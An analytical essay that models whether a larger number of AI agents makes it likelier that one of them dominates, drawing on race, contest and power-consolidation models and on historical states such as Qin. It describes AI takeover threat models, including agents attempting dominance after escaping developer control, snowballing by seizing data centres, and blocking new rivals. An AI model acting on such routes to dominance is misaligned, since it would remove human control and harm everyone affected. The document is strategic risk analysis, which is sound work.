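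Even if agents could commit perfectly, private information would still be a problem, because they would have to agree on weights such as 58 and 42, which depend on each agent's strength. An inspection thorough enough to prove an agent's intentions might also show how strong it is. But the inspection would also expose the agent's flaws, so the agent might refuse it until a binding agreement protected it.

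A merger of all the agents is less likely when there are more of them. If each independently accepts the terms with probability 0.9, the chance that all accept is 0.81 with two agents and 0.35 with ten. But the chance that at least six of the ten accept is above 0.99. If the ten are equally strong and six merge, the other four face a single agent with more resources than they have combined.

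## When more agents make it likelier that one of them dominates

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein infer that more agents make a unipolar outcome less likely because the winner has to defeat every opponent. But each extra opponent could also win. If this second effect is stronger, adding agents lowers each agent's chance of dominating while raising the chance that one of them does.

### The number of agents at which the chance peaks

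Suppose each agent has a 0.1 chance of getting into a position to attempt dominance, for instance because its developer loses control of it. An agent in that position then has an independent 0.8 chance of beating each rival. A given agent therefore dominates with probability 0.1 × 0.8^(N − 1). Adding this up over all N agents, the chance that any of them dominates is

N × 0.1 × 0.8^(N − 1)

| Number of agents | Chance that a given agent dominates | Chance that any agent dominates |
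|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Going from two agents to four cuts each agent's chance of dominating by more than a third, but the chance of a unipolar outcome rises from 0.16 to 0.20. With twenty agents, the chance of a unipolar outcome is only 0.03, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's conclusion holds only when there are many agents.

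To find the peak, write r for the chance of beating each rival. Adding one agent to N multiplies the number of possible winners by (N + 1)/N and each one's chance by r. The total therefore rises if r × (N + 1)/N is above 1, which means

N < r / (1 − r)

With r = 0.8, the right-hand side is 4. The total rises up to four agents, stays the same at five, and falls after that.

The peak moves quickly to larger numbers of agents as r gets closer to 1. If r is 0.5, a second agent adds nothing to the total. If r is 0.9, the total peaks at 0.39 with nine or ten agents, and if r is 0.95, it peaks at 0.75 with nineteen or twenty. The chance of getting into position affects only the height of the curve. Doubling that chance to 0.2 raises the peak to 0.41 but leaves it at four and five agents.

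Some combinations of the two inputs are impossible, because the chance that some agent dominates can't exceed the chance that some agent gets into position. With ten agents and r = 0.99, the formula gives a 0.91 chance that one dominates, but if the agents get into position independently, the chance that at least one does so is only 0.65. Several agents will sometimes be in position together, and they can't all have a 0.99 chance of beating one another.

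Adding agents makes it likelier that one of them dominates only if it also leads to more attempts at dominance. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, only the leader ever attacks, so there is one attempt however many agents exist, and extra rivals can only lower its chance of success.

A third agent cuts each attempt's chance of success by 20%, so the expected number of successes rises only if the expected number of attempts rises by more than 25%. If each agent still has a 0.1 chance of getting into position, expected attempts rise by 50% and expected successes rise too. If the third agent makes everyone more cautious and that chance falls to 0.08, expected attempts rise by only 20%, and expected successes fall slightly, from 0.160 to 0.154.

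The calculation also assumes that an agent's chances of beating each rival are independent. If an agent beats either all its rivals or none, the total chance that one of five agents dominates is 0.40 instead of 0.20.

### Why competition may lead to more attempts

The 0.1 might rise with the number of agents, because developers in a crowded race have more reason to be careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

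A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

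s × e / μ = 1 / n

so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Each additional team makes the others less likely to win, so they lose less on average by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

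| Number of teams | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the first column, going from five teams to ten lowers each team's chance of causing the disaster from 0.12 to 0.08 but raises the total chance of disaster from 0.60 to 0.80.

Adding teams can instead lower the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If the maximum capability, μ, is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 0.030 with two teams to 0.013 with five. Only teams with low capability take risks, and the best of five teams rarely has low capability. Armstrong and colleagues show this decrease for two and five teams, but their formula implies that the chance rises again with more teams. A team takes risks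 if its capability is below e × (n − 1) + 1, where n is the number of teams. This threshold is 1.5 for two teams, 3 for five and 5.5 for ten. With ten teams, it is above the maximum capability of 5, so every team takes some risk and the chance of disaster rises to 0.17.

The model stops when the first AI exists, so it includes no rival agents that could resist. If a disaster means that an AI agent attempts dominance, and the other teams' agents are ready soon enough that it must beat them all, with a 0.8 chance against each, the first column's formula gives the chance that it dominates. That chance is 0 with two teams, 0.21 with three, 0.26 with four, 0.25 with five and 0.11 with ten. It rises at first because extra teams encourage carelessness more than they add resistance, but beyond four teams the added resistance has the larger effect.

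These numbers are only illustrations. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, that less safety always means more speed, and that no outside authority intervenes. They suggest that teams could merge, build trust or agree to be more careful than they would be at equilibrium. A real disaster also need not involve an agent that wants to dominate.

Competition between agents that already exist can have a similar effect. Eggert and Kolmar (2004) ask in *Contests with Size Effects* whether people become more aggressive when a group gets larger. In one of their contests, n contestants compete for shares of a prize, and a parameter b between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each contestant's effort affects its share.

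For a fixed prize of 100 and b = 0.5, each contestant puts 12.5 into fighting if there are two and 4.5 if there are ten. Each one fights less because it has less to gain, but the total rises from 25 to 45. If every contestant instead adds 100 to the prize, each one's effort rises from 25 with two contestants to 45 with ten. So agents that bring resources worth capturing could make the others more aggressive, while agents that only divide up a fixed pool would make each of them less so. However, the contestants only fight over shares, and more effort doesn't necessarily mean more attempts to eliminate anyone.

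### Snowballing

The formula with r = 0.8 gives an attacker the same chance against its last rival as against its first. If an attacker can take over the resources of the agents it defeats, its chance should improve with each victory. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model omits this effect because it has a single round.

Take five agents with one unit of resources each, and suppose that an agent's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the two sides' combined resources. An attacker that captures nothing has a chance of 1/2 against each of four rivals, or 1/16 against all of them. If it captures everything its victims had, it fights with 1 unit against 1, then with 2 against 1, and so on:

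1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5

Snowballing therefore more than triples its chance. If the survivors keep fighting until only one is left, a unipolar outcome is certain, and each of the five agents has a 1/5 chance of winning.

A simple gambling game shows how the number of players affects this kind of contest. In each round, two randomly chosen players each bet one unit on a fair coin toss. Players with nothing left drop out, and the game ends when one player has everything.

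Because every bet is fair, a player's expected holding never changes. At the end, the player has either everything or nothing, so its chance of having everything equals its initial share of the total. If ten players start with 10 units each, any given player has a 0.1 chance of winning everything, but one of them is certain to do so.

The expected number of rounds equals the total found by multiplying the starting holdings of each pair of players and adding up the products. When players with holdings x and y bet, the product of their holdings becomes (x + 1)(y − 1) or (x − 1)(y + 1), and the average of these is x × y − 1. Their combined holding doesn't change, so neither does the sum of their products with any third player's holding. The total for the current holdings therefore falls by 1 per round on average, and it reaches zero when one player has everything.

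| Players with 10 units each | Pairs | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 45 | 4,500 |

With more players, a single winner takes longer to emerge, but one still does. Much of the delay comes from the resources that new players bring. If a fixed total of 100 units is instead divided among the players, the game lasts 2,500 rounds on average with two players, 4,500 with ten and 4,950 with a hundred. The game would also take fewer days if several pairs bet at the same time, though the number of bets would stay the same.

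The delay can still prevent anyone from winning everything if something else might end the contest first. Suppose the game has a 1% chance of stopping for good after each round, for example because the players find a defence that always works. With two players who have 10 units each, the chance that one of them wins everything before the game stops is about 46%. With five such players it is below 2%, and with ten it is below 0.01%. The true chances for five and ten players are lower still, because these limits count only the rounds in which the eventual winner takes part.

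In this game, having more agents protects against dominance only if the fighting can end. If it can't, more agents change only who wins and when. If a lasting settlement or a reliable defence could emerge at any time, each extra agent with its own resources allows more time for that outcome.

The fair game understates snowballing in one respect, because a rich player is no more likely to win the next bet than a poor one. An AI agent with more computing power might win more often and for larger stakes. But a losing agent might wipe or destroy its computers, leaving little to capture.

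### How decisive fighting is

The gamblers can keep what they own only by winning bets. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, examines contestants who divide their effort between producing with the resources they have and fighting to take or defend resources. "Anarchy" here means that nobody regulates the contestants from above, which needn't mean chaos. Hirshleifer finds that anarchy lasts only if the returns to fighting effort diminish strongly and every contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. If anarchy breaks down, the result may be a hierarchy or a formless state in which nobody holds on to resources.

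The first condition concerns how decisive fighting is, meaning how much an advantage in effort improves the result. Suppose two agents repeatedly divide 100 units in proportion to their current resources raised to the power m. This simplifies Hirshleifer's model by having the agents put everything into the contest. If they start with 60 and 40, their ratio is 1.5, and each round raises the ratio to the power m. After three rounds, the leader has about 51 units if m is 0.5, still 60 if m is 1, and about 96 if m is 2.

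Leads shrink when m is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. The ratio between any two agents' shares changes in the same way in a larger group, so the number of agents doesn't affect whether a lead grows. A hundred agents would converge on equal shares with m = 0.5, and the one that started ahead would end up with nearly everything with m = 2.

The number of agents does matter for the second condition. In another of Eggert and Kolmar's contests, agents divide their time between producing goods and fighting over what everyone has produced. In the version where the number of agents has no effect on productivity, each agent's equilibrium income, as a fraction of what it would have if nobody fought, is

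1 / (1 + b × (n − 1))

When b, which measures how decisive fighting is, equals 0.5, agents spend a third of their time fighting if there are two of them and 82% if there are ten. Each agent's income falls from 0.67 to 0.18. If an agent needs an income of at least 0.25 to keep running, at most seven can coexist. The limit is four if b is 1 and sixteen if b is 0.2.

Crowding of this kind could eliminate agents, but it doesn't by itself leave a single winner, because the survivors' incomes recover as others disappear. An eighth agent would push everyone's income below the minimum, but once one had failed, the remaining seven could survive. Crowding would lead to dominance if a survivor captured the failed agent's resources and used them against the rest.

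Agents may also become more productive by specialising and trading. If an hour of each agent's work produces twice as much when the number of agents doubles, income with b = 0.5 rises from 1.33 with two agents to 1.82 with ten. A larger group is then easier to sustain, even though its members still spend most of their time fighting.

### Shared, oligarchic and dictatorial end states

Hirshleifer's conditions say when several powers can last, but not how many of them will remain. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, addresses this with a model of societies in which players build up power over time. Power wears away unless a player pays to maintain it, and building it quickly costs disproportionately more. In each period the players compete for a fixed amount of resources, and player i wins with probability

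e^(λxᵢ) / (e^(λx₁) + … + e^(λx_N))

where xᵢ is the player's power and λ sets how decisive power is. If λ is 4, a player with one unit more power than another is about 55 times as likely to win.

Papazyan proves that the only stable end states are dictatorships with one powerful player, oligarchies with several equally powerful players, and shared states in which all players have full power or none has any. Which one a society reaches depends on where it starts. Closely matched players push one another to keep investing in power, so they all gain it. A player that is far behind gains little from investing and lets its power decay. So if two of three players start well ahead of the third, they become an oligarchy, while a single player that starts well ahead of both others becomes a dictator.

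The state in which everyone has full power becomes unstable once the group is large enough. Among N equally powerful players, a little extra power is worth λ × (N − 1) / N² per unit. This value shrinks as N grows, because a player facing many strong opponents can barely improve its chances. When it falls below the cost of maintaining power, players stop maintaining full power.

Papazyan simulates groups of two to ten players and measures what share of all possible starting points leads to each kind of end state. The simulations set λ to 4 and the marginal cost of maintaining full power to 0.3 per unit. The value of extra power among equals falls from 1.00 with two players to 0.36 with ten. It stays above 0.3, so the shared state is stable throughout the simulated range. Beyond that range, the value is 0.306 with twelve players and 0.284 with thirteen, so the shared state fails at thirteen.

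However, this failure doesn't imply a single ruler, because twenty players under the same settings could still end up with as many as twelve oligarchs. Papazyan's own condition also implies that a state in which nobody has power remains stable in large groups, as long as a player starting from nothing faces a positive cost. That weakens the paper's broader claim that a few people must end up with the power in large societies, since the players might all disarm instead.

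Papazyan's dictator is also not dominant in the sense used for AI agents, because the powerless players survive and sometimes win. Under the simulation's settings, a dictator with full power among ten players wins only 86% of the time. Its opponents' combined pressure also forces it to hold more power as the group grows, from 0.60 units with one opponent to the maximum of 1 with five. An AI agent that could permanently disable its opponents would not face this pressure.

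Papazyan's result concerns players who are already nearly equal. Raising the decisiveness parameter λ from 4 to 8 lets up to 25 of them share power instead of 12, because each has a strong reason to keep up when small advantages matter a lot. This seems to contradict Hirshleifer's finding that very decisive fighting destroys anarchy, but when players start out unequal, a higher λ makes the leader pull away faster. AI agents that finish their takeoffs months apart would more likely start out unequal.

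Papazyan's result also depends on the players caring only about the present period. If they cared enough about the distant future, the only stable state would be the one in which everyone has full power, because reaching full power takes limited effort and its benefits last indefinitely. This complicates the suggestion, from the work on the decision to attack, that agents would be safer if they cared less about the distant future. Such agents would gain less from dominance, but in a large group they might also stop making the effort that keeps power shared.

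Papazyan leaves coalitions to later research, so the model probably overstates how stable dictatorship would be among players who can form alliances.

### What the history of states can tell us

States are the best-known powerful actors with no authority above them, but not the only ones. In *Anarchy and its breakdown*, a later version of the same work, Hirshleifer (2009) groups international struggles over resources with gang wars in Prohibition-era Chicago, disputes between miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and animals defending territory.

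*Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. Some systems stayed divided and others came under one dominant power. This counts against the common assumption that systems of states resist domination because weaker states unite against the strongest.

Ancient China is the clearest case of snowballing. Seven major states remained late in the Warring States period. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered the other six one after another, and each conquest gave it more land and people and left fewer states to resist. Having six rivals did not stop Qin from dominating, whereas modern Europe never came under one lasting ruler.

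In such cases, a small number of states can be a result of domination as well as a cause, because conquest may already have removed the others. Systems with many states also tend to differ from those with few in geography, technology and ways of governing. Isolating the effect of the number requires varying it while holding everything else constant, which Papazyan does in simulations but which is impossible with historical cases.

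AI agents differ from states in ways that affect snowballing. A conqueror of land has to govern people who may resist for generations, and may need years to turn their labour and taxes into new armies. An AI agent that took over a data centre intact could run copies of itself there within hours, so its second attack might be much stronger than its first and come before any rival had time to react. But it would still need electricity, staff and replacement parts, which people could cut off.

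Victories in history were also rarely permanent. The Qin dynasty fell in 206 BC, fifteen years after completing its conquests. Rulers die, heirs quarrel and provinces break away, so a system united under one power often divides again. An AI agent wouldn't age, and it might make copies that reliably kept its goals. If so, one period of dominance could end the competition for good. But if the copies' goals drifted apart, they would become new rivals, as parts of past empires have.

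People could also keep building new AI agents. A dominant agent would have to stop every developer from producing a serious rival, whereas Qin did not have to stop anyone from creating new states. New agents would be like players who join the gambling game with fresh money before the earlier players have finished. One player could then win only by eliminating others faster than they arrived, or by stopping them from joining.
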